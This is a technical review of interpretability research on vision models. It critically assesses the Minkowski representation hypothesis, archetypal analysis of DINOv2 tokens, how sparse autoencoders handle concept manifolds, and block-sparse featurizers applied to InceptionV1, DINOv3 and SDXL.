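The angles between atoms depend on the autoencoder, but Fel and colleagues also studied the activations directly. They first trained a linear classifier for each layer to identify each token's position in the image. It was nearly perfect in the early layers and could still recover exact positions up to layer 8, after which its accuracy collapsed. The number of dimensions used for position also shrank, to two in the final layers. DINOv2 seems to go from a separate code for each position to something like a horizontal and a vertical coordinate.

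The three dense position features, "left", "right" and "bottom", could be parts of one two-dimensional concept. An autoencoder's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs at least three atoms to reach points in every direction from the centre of a plane.

Fel and colleagues then analysed the patches of one image at a time with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A few components accounted for much of the variation within an image. When they coloured each patch by its values on the top three, neighbouring patches mostly had similar colours, and the colour changes often followed the outlines of objects. When they analysed five photographs of snow leopards together, the leopards also had similar values across the photographs, despite differences in pose and lighting.

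Similar positions alone do not seem to explain why neighbouring patches look similar. Position mostly corresponded to the third to fifth components rather than the strongest ones. When Fel and colleagues removed the directions that encode position from the tokens of a rabbit photograph, the colours still changed smoothly and followed the rabbit's outline. They suggest that tokens are mixtures of a few landmark points, and they develop this idea into the Minkowski representation hypothesis.

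The smoothness is compatible with the LRH. Neighbouring patches often show parts of the same thing, and attention mixes information between them. If the coefficients of eight features change gradually from patch to patch, the weighted sum of those features changes gradually too. Sparse sums can also lie in a low-dimensional space. If a picture of a rabbit on a lawn involves only 30 features, all its reconstructed tokens lie in a space of at most 30 dimensions, even though the full dictionary covers far more.

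A more direct test would be to draw the same coloured maps from the autoencoder's reconstructions, each a sum of about eight atoms. If these maps were equally smooth, the smoothness would not be evidence against a sparse code. If they broke up into patches of uniform colour, the autoencoder would be replacing continuous variation with discrete steps.

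## Are visual concepts regions between archetypes?

Fel and colleagues propose that each token is a sum of a few mixtures, and that each mixture lies between a handful of extreme points. A patch of rabbit fur would lie near "rabbit" among the animals, near "brown" among the colours and near "fluffy" among the textures. They think this Minkowski representation hypothesis (MRH) explains the smooth variation within an image better than sparse sums of directions do. If it is right, a concept is a point or a region in activation space, not a direction.

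### Adding up mixtures

A convex combination of points is a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The convex combinations of two points form the line segment between them, and those of three points form a triangle. The convex combinations of any finite set of points form a flat-sided shape called a polytope. In the MRH, the corners of a polytope are archetypes, and the group of archetypes that spans one polytope is a tile.

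The Minkowski sum of two shapes, written ⊕, consists of every point that we can get by adding a point of one shape to a point of the other. Here is a made-up example in the plane:

| Tile | Archetypes |
|---|---|
| Animal | rabbit (4, 0), cat (0, 4), bird (0, 0) |
| Position | left (−1, −1), right (1, 1) |

Suppose a patch shows a slightly cat-like rabbit right of centre. The animal part of its activation is 0.8 rabbit and 0.2 cat, or (3.2, 0.8). The position part is 0.25 left and 0.75 right, or (0.5, 0.5). The activation is the sum of the two parts, (3.7, 1.3).

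All possible sums fill a pentagon with corners at (−1, −1), (3, −1), (5, 1), (1, 5) and (−1, 3). A bird on the right has the activation (1, 1), which is inside the pentagon. An animal in the centre that is half bird, a quarter rabbit and a quarter cat has the same activation. This can happen because the two tiles have three free weights between them, while a plane has only two dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a few tiles could easily avoid giving different combinations the same activation.

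For the formal definition, take c archetypes in d dimensions, with c much larger than d, and divide them into m tiles that don't overlap. Let Pᵢ be the polytope of tile i. The MRH holds for a layer if

- the set of its activations is P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ … ⊕ P_m, and
- every activation has a block-convex code, meaning that it is a sum of convex combinations from a few active tiles, far fewer than m.

The published version by Fel and colleagues adds a third condition, that archetypes which are active together form blocks that match the tiles.

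Taken literally, the first two conditions conflict. Most corners of the full sum need a contribution from every tile, but a block-convex code allows contributions from only a few tiles. Fel and colleagues add that different inputs select different tiles, so the activations form a union of many smaller sums.

The MRH is close to the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). If a feature's coefficient ranges from 0 to 1, its contribution lies on the segment from the origin to its atom, and that segment is a tile with two archetypes. A sparse sum of such features therefore already fits the MRH. The MRH adds larger tiles, in which more "rabbit" means less "cat", and an upper limit on every contribution. The seven weekdays, which lie on a circle in some language models, could form one tile with seven corners. Fel and colleagues describe the MRH as a refinement of the LRH and do not claim that their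 results contradict the LRH.

The idea of concepts as regions comes from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. In his theory of conceptual spaces, objects are points in spaces with dimensions such as colour, weight or temperature. A concept is a convex region, which means that if two objects belong to it, so does everything on the straight line between them. Fel and colleagues match their archetypes to his prototypes. The match is loose, because a prototype is a category's most typical member and an archetype is an extreme one. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), which adopts the sum-of-mixtures picture, gives an intuitive reason to expect such spaces for images, which is that visual properties are continuous. For example, two bananas never have exactly the same length and shade of yellow.

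### Why attention produces mixtures

The main theoretical argument for the MRH is that attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens, computes sums of convex combinations. A layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given token, each head does the following:

1. It computes a query vector from the token and compares it with a key vector from every token, which gives one score per token.
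2. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. It outputs Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a value vector computed from token j.

An attention head's weights are positive and sum to one, so its output is a convex combination of the value vectors and lies in their convex hull, a polytope. The layer then multiplies the output by a matrix W. Since W(Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ) = Σⱼ αⱼ(Wvⱼ), this moves the corners of the polytope but leaves the weights unchanged. Finally, the layer adds together one point from each head's polytope (its tile), so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of those polytopes.

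Fel and colleagues also show that the output moves towards a corner of the polytope when attention concentrates on one token. If one token's score exceeds each of the other 260 by at least 10, the output's distance from that token's corner is at most about 1.2% of the polytope's diameter.

This derivation is correct, but it proves much less than the MRH claims. The biggest gap is that the value vectors come from the image, so each image has its own polytopes, whereas the MRH requires one set of archetypes for the whole layer. Attention alone gives no reason to expect the "rabbit" corner in one photograph to be near the "rabbit" corner in another.

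The derivation also covers only one step of the layer. The layer adds the heads' output to the token's existing vector, then applies a non-linear MLP to the result. Non-linear functions don't preserve mixtures. A ReLU, for instance, turns −1 and 1 into 0 and 1, whose midpoint is 0.5, but it turns the original midpoint, 0, into 0. Layer normalisation, which rescales every token, causes a similar problem. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that many normalisation steps become affine (a matrix plus a constant) after training, once their mean and variance are fixed. That is true of batch normalisation, but vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which computes a new mean and variance for every token even after training.

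Lying inside a polytope isn't informative by itself either, because any finite set of vectors lies inside some polytope. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026), which also describes attention with Minkowski sums, gives an example in which the number of corners grows from 6 with one head to 36 with two and 216 with three. Its polytopes are made of keys, so they describe where attention goes, not what the heads output. With 261 value vectors in each of DINOv2's 12 heads, there are about 10²⁹ combinations of corners, and a shape with that many potential corners could be practically round.

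The claim would be stronger if the heads could reach every point of their polytopes. Fel and colleagues prove that they can, assuming a head can produce any set of weights. That assumption fails in the DINOv2 model they study, where a query has only 64 numbers and the 261 scores can therefore vary in at most 64 independent ways. The heads might still reach every point, since different weights can give the same output, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

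Fel and colleagues also cite DINOv2's training as support. Two extra networks each compared the model's outputs with 128,000 learned prototypes and turned the results into probabilities. This may make tokens more likely to cluster around reference points. But the probabilities only measure how well an output matches each prototype, and the training never reconstructs a token as a mixture of prototypes.

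### Do straight paths leave the data?

Fel and colleagues ran three tests on DINOv2's final-layer tokens, one for each condition. In the published paper's appendix, they call the results "compatible evidence, not proof" and the MRH a working hypothesis.

In the first test, Fel and colleagues moved in a straight line from one token to another and measured how far each point on the line was from the nearest real tokens. The line quickly left the data. They then built paths that went from token to token through a chain of nearest neighbours, and these stayed close to the data throughout. They interpret these paths as walks along the faces of polytopes.

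However, the first condition of the MRH predicts the opposite result for straight lines. If two activations are p + q and p′ + q′, where p and p′ are in one polytope and q and q′ are in another, their midpoint is the midpoint of p and p′ plus the midpoint of q and q′. Polytopes are convex, so each of these two midpoints lies inside its polytope, and their sum lies inside the Minkowski sum. The same holds for every other point on the line between the two activations, so if activations filled a Minkowski sum, a straight line between any two of them would never leave it.

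The looser version of the MRH, in which different inputs select different tiles, does fit the result. If one token uses the "animal" tile and another uses the "vehicle" tile, their midpoint uses both, which real tokens may never do. But the LRH can explain the result in the same way. If two tokens each have eight active features and share none, their midpoint has 16 active features at half strength, twice as many as a normal token has.

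The success of the neighbour paths is also unsurprising, because every stop is a real token and the next stop is one of its nearest neighbours, so the path is unlikely to move far from the data. One could check whether the test can distinguish the two hypotheses by running it on artificial tokens, each a sum of eight random atoms from the DINOv2 dictionary. If straight lines leave the artificial data as quickly as they leave the real data, the result is no evidence for polytopes.

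### Ten archetypes for one image

The second test uses archetypal analysis, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994. Wedenborg, Hinrich and Mørup (2026), in *Efficient and Generalizable Archetypal Analysis for Discrete Data*, describe it as an alternative to sorting data into clusters or projecting them onto perpendicular components. It looks for a few archetypes a₁, …, a_p and a set of weights z that minimise

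Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Σⱼ zᵢⱼaⱼ‖²

Archetypal analysis approximates each data point xᵢ as a convex combination of archetypes, and each archetype is itself a convex combination of data points. Building archetypes from the data keeps them realistic, because they can't lie outside the convex hull of the data.

Fel and colleagues applied archetypal analysis to the tokens of one image at a time. With about ten archetypes per image, it reconstructed the tokens at least as well as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They consider this striking because archetypal analysis is much more constrained. Its reconstructions have to lie between the archetypes, whereas an SAE can give its atoms any positive coefficient.

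Archetypal analysis has much more freedom in another respect, because it fits its archetypes to the image it reconstructs, while the SAE has to use the same 32,000 atoms for every image. For an image with 261 tokens, ten archetypes contain 7,680 numbers, and the mixtures add nine free weights per token, or 2,349 in total. An SAE with eight active features per token has about 2,088 coefficients for the whole image, plus the record of which features are active.

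The SAE may also have been a weak baseline. Unusually, every atom in Fel and colleagues' dictionary must be an average of real activations. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) removed this constraint from SAEs of the same type and found that reconstruction improved. If Fel and colleagues used their main dictionary for the comparison, an ordinary SAE might have done better than ten archetypes.

Most of the result can probably be explained without polytopes, by the tokens of an image lying close to a low-dimensional space. Ten archetypes span a flat space of at most nine dimensions, so archetypal analysis can only succeed if the tokens lie close to such a space. The coloured maps had already suggested that they do. PCA with nine components finds the best nine-dimensional space, so its squared error can never be higher than that of ten archetypes. If requiring mixtures of archetypes adds almost no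 error over PCA, the tokens do lie between a few corners, but if it adds a lot, they just lie in a low-dimensional space, which the LRH also allows.

Fel and colleagues argue that a random point in a high-dimensional space is very unlikely to lie between a few others. That is true, but the argument has the same limitation. It shows that an image's tokens don't spread out in all 768 dimensions, but it is weak evidence about the shape they form in the dimensions they do use.

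A better test of the MRH would reuse the archetypes. One could find them in a few thousand photographs, then keep them fixed and try to reconstruct the tokens of other photographs by fitting only the weights. *Pattern-Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this way of fitting new data points. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (2026) does something similar for pretrained vision models. It normalises each token, projects it to 256 numbers and describes it as a mixture of corners that all tokens in all images share. But this polytope belongs to a layer that the method adds to the model, so even a very accurate classifier built on it wouldn't show that the model's own activations are mixtures. The method also uses a single polytope, whereas the MRH needs a sum of several.

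### Do the archetypes form tiles?

Archetypal analysis treats all archetypes as one tile, so the second test cannot show whether several tiles add up. For the third test, Fel and colleagues multiplied the weights of every pair of archetypes on each token and summed the products over the tokens. When they sorted the archetypes by similarity, the table of sums had bright blocks along the diagonal, which means that some groups of archetypes were active together and rarely with the rest. Fel and colleagues interpret these groups as tiles.

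Sorting by similarity makes blocks easier to see in almost any table, so the result needs a comparison with shuffled data. If the table combined archetypes from separately analysed images, blocks would appear automatically, because each token's weights would involve only archetypes from its own image.

It is also unclear why archetypes from the same tile should be active together, since they compete for weight. Suppose half of all tokens are 0.9 rabbit and 0.1 cat, the other half are the reverse, and "left" and "right" follow the same pattern independently. The average product for "rabbit" and "cat" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For "rabbit" and "left", which belong to different tiles, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Grouping archetypes by how strongly they are active together would therefore put "rabbit" with "left" and separate it from "cat". Blocks match tiles only under further assumptions, for instance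 that tokens usually lie well between the corners and that different tiles are rarely active at the same time. The second assumption fits badly with Fel and colleagues' example of a rabbit token that combines an animal, a position and a depth.

Regions don't have to be polytopes. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes the activations of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, as overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and a few directions in which it varies. These regions allow smooth local variation but have no corners. A similar account might also explain the DINOv2 results, and none of the three tests rules it out.

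### Does steering have a maximum?

If the MRH is right, researchers should steer a model by moving an activation towards an archetype and stopping when they reach it. Under the LRH, they add a direction to the activation, with no defined stopping point.

In the example with the pentagon, the cat-like rabbit was at (3.7, 1.3). To make it as rabbit-like as possible without changing its position in the picture, we replace its animal part with the "rabbit" archetype, (4, 0), which gives (4.5, 0.5). If we instead push the activation along (1, 0), the direction of the "rabbit" archetype, it gets closer to (4.5, 0.5) until the push reaches 0.8. After that it moves away, and at a push of 1.0 it leaves the pentagon.

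Fel and colleagues suggest this could explain why steering with SAE features often stops helping, or starts to do harm, when the steering is too strong. They recommend tracking how close an activation is to the archetype and stopping steering once it no longer gets closer.

A plateau in the effect of steering is weak evidence for archetypes, though. Joseph and colleagues saw one when they steered CLIP, but layer normalisation would also produce it. Layer normalisation rescales every token to a standard size, so once the added vector is much larger than the rest of the activation, doubling it changes almost nothing. Harm from strong steering is also compatible with the LRH, because a coefficient far above its normal range gives the later layers inputs they weren't trained on.

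A more specific prediction is that archetypes in the same tile compete. If "rabbit" and "cat" share a tile and "left" belongs to another, moving an activation towards "rabbit" should reduce "cat" but leave "left" unchanged. Under the LRH, the effect on "cat" would depend on the angle between the two atoms and should be small if they are nearly perpendicular. Testing this would first require knowing which archetypes share a tile.

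### One shape, several decompositions

Even with perfect data, there may be no unique set of tiles to find. Fel and colleagues show that different collections of polytopes can have the same Minkowski sum. Their example is a rectangle, the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment. There are infinitely many ways to split the horizontal segment into two shorter ones without changing the rectangle. Such a split would hardly matter in practice, since the pieces still point in the same direction.

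A hexagon shows a more serious ambiguity. Take the one with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). It is the sum of three segments, and also the sum of two triangles:

| Tile | As three segments | As two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (1, −1) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 0), (−1, 0) | (0, 0), (−1, 0), (0, −1) |
| 3 | (0, 0), (0, 1) | none |

With segments, the activation (1, 0) is the sum of two archetypes, (1, −1) and (0, 1), but with triangles it is a single archetype. The segments are three ordinary features with coefficients between 0 and 1, although three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular. So we can't always tell from the shape of the activations whether we need the larger tiles of the MRH or separate features are enough.

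Fel and colleagues' general proof uses the support function of a shape, which gives the shape's furthest extent in each direction. When shapes add, their support functions add too. The proof splits the total into two parts by subtracting a smaller support function from it, but this can fail because the difference is not always the support function of a shape. A triangle can only be written as a sum of smaller copies of itself (or single points). Some shapes therefore have essentially one decomposition, but others, such as the hexagon, have more than one.

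The ambiguity also concerns only which activations are possible, not how often each occurs. Three independent features would distribute tokens over the hexagon differently than two three-way categories would, and a method could exploit that difference. Training may also favour some solutions over others. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studied an artificial task that attention heads can solve in several equivalent ways, some with heads that share positions. Training consistently led to the solution in which each head had its own positions.

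Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers should look at more than one layer's activations. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) makes the related point that once attention heads' outputs have been added, the sum alone doesn't determine what each head contributed. But researchers can record each head's weights and output before the addition, and these recordings could test Fel and colleagues' prediction that the block structure will appear head by head.

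The recordings would reveal the tiles only if each tile corresponds to one head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that the interpretable components of attention in a language model usually span several heads. If DINOv2 is similar, a tile for "animals" could be spread over many heads, and each head could contribute to many tiles.

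## Are visual concepts multidimensional and curved?

At least one visual concept, the orientation of a curve, is multidimensional and curved. When a curve in a picture rotates, the activations of the image classifier InceptionV1 move around a closed loop, which no single direction can describe. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) estimate that the average concept in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, has two to four dimensions. The evidence for this broader claim is weaker because the estimate depends on how one counts dimensions.

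The loop is an example of a manifold, a smooth set of points that has few dimensions and may be curved. Unlike the polytopes of the Minkowski hypothesis, a manifold doesn't have to be convex. A circle, for instance, isn't convex because the midpoint between two points on it lies inside the circle, not on it.

### Ten neurons and the gaps between them

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Each neuron prefers one orientation and responds less and less as the curve turns away from it. Brightness, texture and colour don't affect the response. The neurons are active at only about 10% of the positions in an image, and together they cover all orientations.

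*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes the same finding in terms of whole activations. It calls orientation a tuning dimension because the activation changes along a path as one property of the image changes. Researchers had also found such paths by hand in a later layer for the number of fruit, the number of people and the blurriness of foliage.

The ten neurons cover the orientations coarsely. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on the early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the neurons. Under the strong LRH, each of these would be a separate concept with its own direction. But orientation is continuous, so a larger dictionary could always divide it more finely, and there may be no true number of curve detectors.

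### What does it cost to tile a circle?

In the simplest model, a curve with orientation θ has the activation (cos θ, sin θ), a point on a circle. Suppose an SAE covers the circle with N evenly spaced atoms and uses one at a time. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest atom, the best coefficient is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. Averaged over the circle, the unexplained share of the variance is

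½ − (N / 4π) sin(2π / N)

| Dictionary | Inner product of neighbouring atoms | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 atoms | 0 | 18% |
| 8 atoms | 0.71 | 5% |
| 16 atoms | 0.92 | 1.3% |
| One two-dimensional block | – | 0% |

Doubling the number of atoms cuts the error to about a quarter, so reducing it to 0.1% takes 58 atoms. Neighbouring atoms also become more alike, which violates the low-coherence condition. Tiling could therefore explain some of the tight clusters of atoms in the DINOv2 dictionary from *Into the Rabbit Hull*.

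The table is slightly unfair to the SAE, because the block uses two coefficients for each point and the SAE uses only one. If the SAE could use two atoms per point, three atoms 120 degrees apart would reconstruct the circle perfectly, because every point lies between two of them. Tiling the circle therefore helps an SAE only when a second active atom would be more useful elsewhere.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

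Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, develop a general theory of what SAEs do with manifolds. They assume that an activation is an additive mixture of manifolds:

a = m₁ + m₂ + …

Each term is a point on a different manifold, and only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the mixture is the sparse sum of the LRH. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a working model and don't claim that real networks follow it exactly.

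An SAE can represent a manifold such as the loop of orientations in three ways:

- **Capture:** A small, fixed group of atoms spans the space that contains the whole loop. The same atoms reconstruct every orientation, with different coefficients.
- **Shattering:** Each atom covers one range of orientations, and atoms for different ranges are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** Several atoms are active for each orientation. The active set changes gradually as the curve rotates, and the total number of atoms is much larger than the loop needs.

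They prove that capture works if the dictionary contains k atoms that span the manifold's k-dimensional space, the reconstruction error is low, and the coherence of the whole dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). That limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a manifold that spans six dimensions. The DINOv2 dictionary has pairs of nearly opposite atoms, so its coherence is close to 1 and the theorem does not apply to it. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with a slower search that can use negative coefficients.

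To see which of the three happens in practice, Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on artificial data. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, drawn from a set of 48 that included circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAEs shattered the manifolds when too few atoms could be active and diluted them when too many could. By one measure, capture was best with about 4 active atoms, but the atoms formed the clearest groups with 8 to 16. The second range makes more sense because these manifolds span 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them need about ten atoms.

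Bhalla and colleagues then tested SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, using concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than the manifold had dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. In the case of years, some features tracked the last digit, so they were active on every tenth year, while others tracked the decade. They didn't test a vision model, so it is only a guess that SAEs also dilute the concepts of DINOv2.

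### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE has split a manifold among many features, one can try to regroup them afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists originally used to describe magnets. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active on a token and to −1 if it isn't, and then fit

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they avoid each other, after accounting for all the other features. The method groups features with strong couplings of either sign and checks whether each group's activations lie in a low-dimensional space.

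Negative couplings matter because the pieces of a shattered manifold exclude each other. Suppose two curve features are each active on 1% of a million tokens. If they were unrelated, they would coincide on about 100 tokens, so never seeing them together is evidence that they exclude each other. But if each is active on only 0.01% of the tokens, we would expect just 0.01 coincidences between unrelated features, so seeing none is not useful evidence. The method should therefore struggle with rare features.

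In a small test with nine features from three known manifolds, the Ising couplings clearly separated the manifolds, but the similarity of the atoms, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle, did not. On a full SAE, the method recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the uncertainty of scientific measurements.

However, mutual exclusion doesn't prove that features belong to one manifold. Dog breeds, for example, exclude each other even if each has its own direction. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a blog post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of them work, mentions plans for new architectures that would find manifolds directly.

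### How does a block-sparse featurizer work?

The block-sparse featurizer (BSF) is one such architecture. It is an autoencoder whose dictionary consists of small groups of directions, called blocks, that switch on and off together. Fel and colleagues derive it from the additive mixture of manifolds, with the extra assumption that each manifold lies in a low-dimensional flat space. If each space has its own block, and any position within a certain distance of the origin is equally likely for an active block, the most probable code is the one that minimises

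½‖a − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The penalty ignores how many directions a block uses once it is active. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable, so a BSF approximates it:

1. A linear encoder turns the activation into coefficients, which can be positive or negative.
2. For each block, the BSF computes the norm of its coefficients, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.
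3. Block-wise TopK keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets all other coefficients to zero.
4. A linear decoder adds up the directions of the active blocks, weighted by their coefficients.

Suppose one block has coefficients (0.6, −0.8) and another has (0.9, 0.2). Their norms are 1 and 0.92. With k = 1, the BSF keeps the whole first block, even though the largest positive coefficient is in the second.

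The norm is the right thing to compare because the axes inside a block are arbitrary. Rotating them, and rotating the decoder to match, would change the individual coefficients but not the norm or the reconstruction.

The BSF has three variants. The vanilla BSF follows the steps above, and its encoder and decoder can learn different directions. In the Grassmannian BSF, the directions within a block must be perpendicular and have length 1, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, apart from one overall scale. The Group Lasso BSF replaces TopK with a threshold θ, which shrinks whole blocks the way an L1 autoencoder shrinks single coefficients. It multiplies each block's coefficients by 1 − θ/norm and switches the block off if this factor is negative. For example, the block (0.6, −0.8) has norm 1, so with θ = 0.2 it becomes (0.48, −0.64).

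The norm of a BSF feature indicates how strongly a concept is present, as an SAE coefficient does, and the position within the block indicates which version of the concept it is. Fel and colleagues compare this to complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge of a given orientation wherever it lies within a small area. Models of these cells combine several filters and discard the edge's exact position, whereas a BSF keeps the equivalent information.

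### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues tested the BSFs on artificial data with 128 factors in 128 dimensions. Half were single directions and half were curved manifolds, with four factors active at a time. For each factor, they measured how well the best-matching block reconstructed that factor's contribution.

| Method | Average R² per factor |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.99 |
| The three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 |
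| SMixAE, original and modified | 0.71 and 0.85 |
| MFA, original and modified | 0.38 and 0.88 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |

SMixAE and MFA, two methods from work on language models, also use multidimensional units. MFA, the method behind *From Directions to Regions*, treats activations as overlapping clouds. It does badly here because it models each activation by choosing between clouds, whereas these data points are sums of several factors. It improved when Fel and colleagues added up the contributions of several clouds instead.

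The data come from the same kind of process that the BSF assumes, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. The SAE's score also measures how compact its solution is more than how much information it loses, because the SAE could use only as many atoms for each factor as the factor has dimensions. If eight atoms tile a circle and explain 95% of its variance, the two that this test allows would cover a quarter of the circle, for an R² of only 0.24. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a blog post about the method by Fel, Kowal and Byun, accepts that SAEs mostly fragment manifolds rather than lose them.

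### All the curve detectors in one block

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16 directions per block on InceptionV1's activations. They then showed the network synthetic curves at every orientation. One block was active for every curve, and its contribution traced a closed loop as the curve rotated.

Fel and colleagues split this loop into Fourier harmonics, which are components that repeat a whole number of times per rotation. The first harmonic repeats once every 360 degrees and distinguishes all orientations. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for a curve and that curve turned by a half turn. The third repeats every 120 degrees. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues noticed that some curve neurons respond the same way after a half turn. Fel and colleagues' explanation is that these neurons respond to the second harmonic.

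Harmonics can describe any closed loop, so Fel and colleagues checked that the higher ones weren't just noise. They kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of the same total strength and passed the result through the block. The second and third harmonics nearly vanished.

Another alternative, besides noise, is a ring of ordinary tuned neurons, which would also produce higher harmonics. The last row of the table shows the harmonics of an imaginary ring of many neurons spread evenly over all orientations, each with a bell-shaped response whose standard deviation is 20 degrees.

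| Share of variance | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of InceptionV1 | 44% | 26% | 17% | 7% |
| Contribution of the block | 59% | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| Noise test | 66% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Imaginary ring of tuned neurons | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

The imaginary ring closely matches the real network. The harmonics are therefore real, but they may be little more than another way to describe how narrowly the neurons are tuned.

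Fel and colleagues argue that the many separate curve detectors are an artefact of the SAE and not a property of the network. That may be true of the SAE's atoms, but the network's own neurons are tuned to different orientations and together cover the full range. When such neurons respond to a rotating curve, their combined activation moves along a loop, so the loop and the separate detectors are two descriptions of the same thing.

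The weekdays in language models may be seven separate points on a circle, whereas the activation here moves continuously around the loop as the curve in the image rotates. It is still unclear whether later layers use the loop as a unit. One test would be to move the activation around the loop and check whether the network behaves as if the curve had rotated.

The loop is also a harder case than the circle in the earlier calculation. It has only one intrinsic dimension, the orientation, but each harmonic occupies its own plane, so the first three span six dimensions. A two-dimensional block could recover only 59% of the variance in those six dimensions. Eight evenly spaced atoms, used one at a time, would recover about 80%, so a block needs more than two dimensions to beat tiling here.

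### What do blocks find in DINOv3 and SDXL?

Fel and colleagues trained BSFs on patch tokens from DINOv3's final layer. Many blocks had a recognisable internal structure. Positions within an "arch" block run from the bottom of an arch to its top, in both viaducts and churches, and positions within another block run from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets.

They also looked for blocks that respond to lighting, using twelve computer-generated 3D models with the sun at different angles and heights. The norm of one block followed the amount of sunlight on the object at every height of the sun, and another block's norm followed the amount of shadow. Both blocks responded to every object. However, the researchers picked them by ranking blocks on these same 3D models. A single direction can also represent an amount of light, so comparing each block with the best SAE atom would show whether the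 block adds anything.

In two more systematic comparisons with SAEs, BSF blocks were better at detecting an ImageNet class from a single feature, and their heatmaps were smoother. With 64 active features, heatmaps from blocks of four directions were about five times smoother than those from single atoms. But both comparisons give blocks an advantage. The class test used labels to choose the best direction within each block, whereas an SAE atom has only one direction. Pooling directions would also be expected to smooth the heatmaps, because when single atoms tile a circle, moving around it switches one atom's heatmap off and another's on, while the norm of a block covering the circle stays the same.

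The last experiment used SDXL, which generates images from text. Fel and colleagues prompted it for a pretzel and set the "pretzel" block to different values it takes on real activations. This produced pretzels with different twists and braids. For hats, men and cups of coffee, they fitted a flexible grid to the cloud of points in the block and generated one image per grid point. Neighbouring images were similar, but the grid's axes had no clear meaning.

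This steers more naturally than adding more and more of one direction, because it moves between versions of a concept and stays near real activations. Fel and colleagues say that isolated SAE directions can't do this, but their evidence is example images rather than a measured comparison. Setting a group of SAE features to values recorded together could also keep steering near real activations.

### How big should a block be?

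With the same number of active blocks, larger blocks always reconstruct better, so we can't use R² to choose the block size. Fel and colleagues instead use the description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. It counts the bits for the list of active blocks, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

Blocks make the list shorter. Choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes 164 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same directions would have to choose 48 of 24,576 atoms, which takes 497 bits. In the main comparison, though, the SAE has as many atoms as the BSF has blocks, and the same number are active, so the lists are equally long. The BSF does better there because it leaves less error.

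To choose the reconstruction accuracy, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely. Classification and segmentation hardly got worse until R² fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. This standard may be too lenient, because rounding spreads small errors over all the activation values, whereas an autoencoder can lose a whole concept.

At an R² of 0.8, the Grassmannian BSF gave the shortest descriptions with two to four directions per block. The vanilla BSF did best with one to three, so in some settings a single direction was best. The best block size also fell as the dictionary grew. Fel and colleagues caution that the differences near the optimum are small and that only the general advantage of blocks is reliable.

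### Do most concepts have two to four dimensions?

The claim about the dimensions of a typical concept rests mainly on the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's coefficients divided by their variance along the strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and 3 if it is spread equally over three. Fel and colleagues found that the average stable rank levelled off near 3, even in blocks with room for 16 dimensions. They conclude in their blog post that "most concepts" in vision models appear to be multidimensional, and suggest that this is because images show a three-dimensional world.

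The stable rank can be low even when a block uses many dimensions. For example, a block with a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.13 along each of 15 others has a stable rank of about 3, although it uses all 16 directions. Its effective rank, which is based on how evenly the variance is spread, is about 11. The two ranks also differ for the curve block. If each harmonic fills its plane evenly, the block has a stable rank of about 3.4 and an effective rank of about 7, while the loop has one intrinsic dimension.

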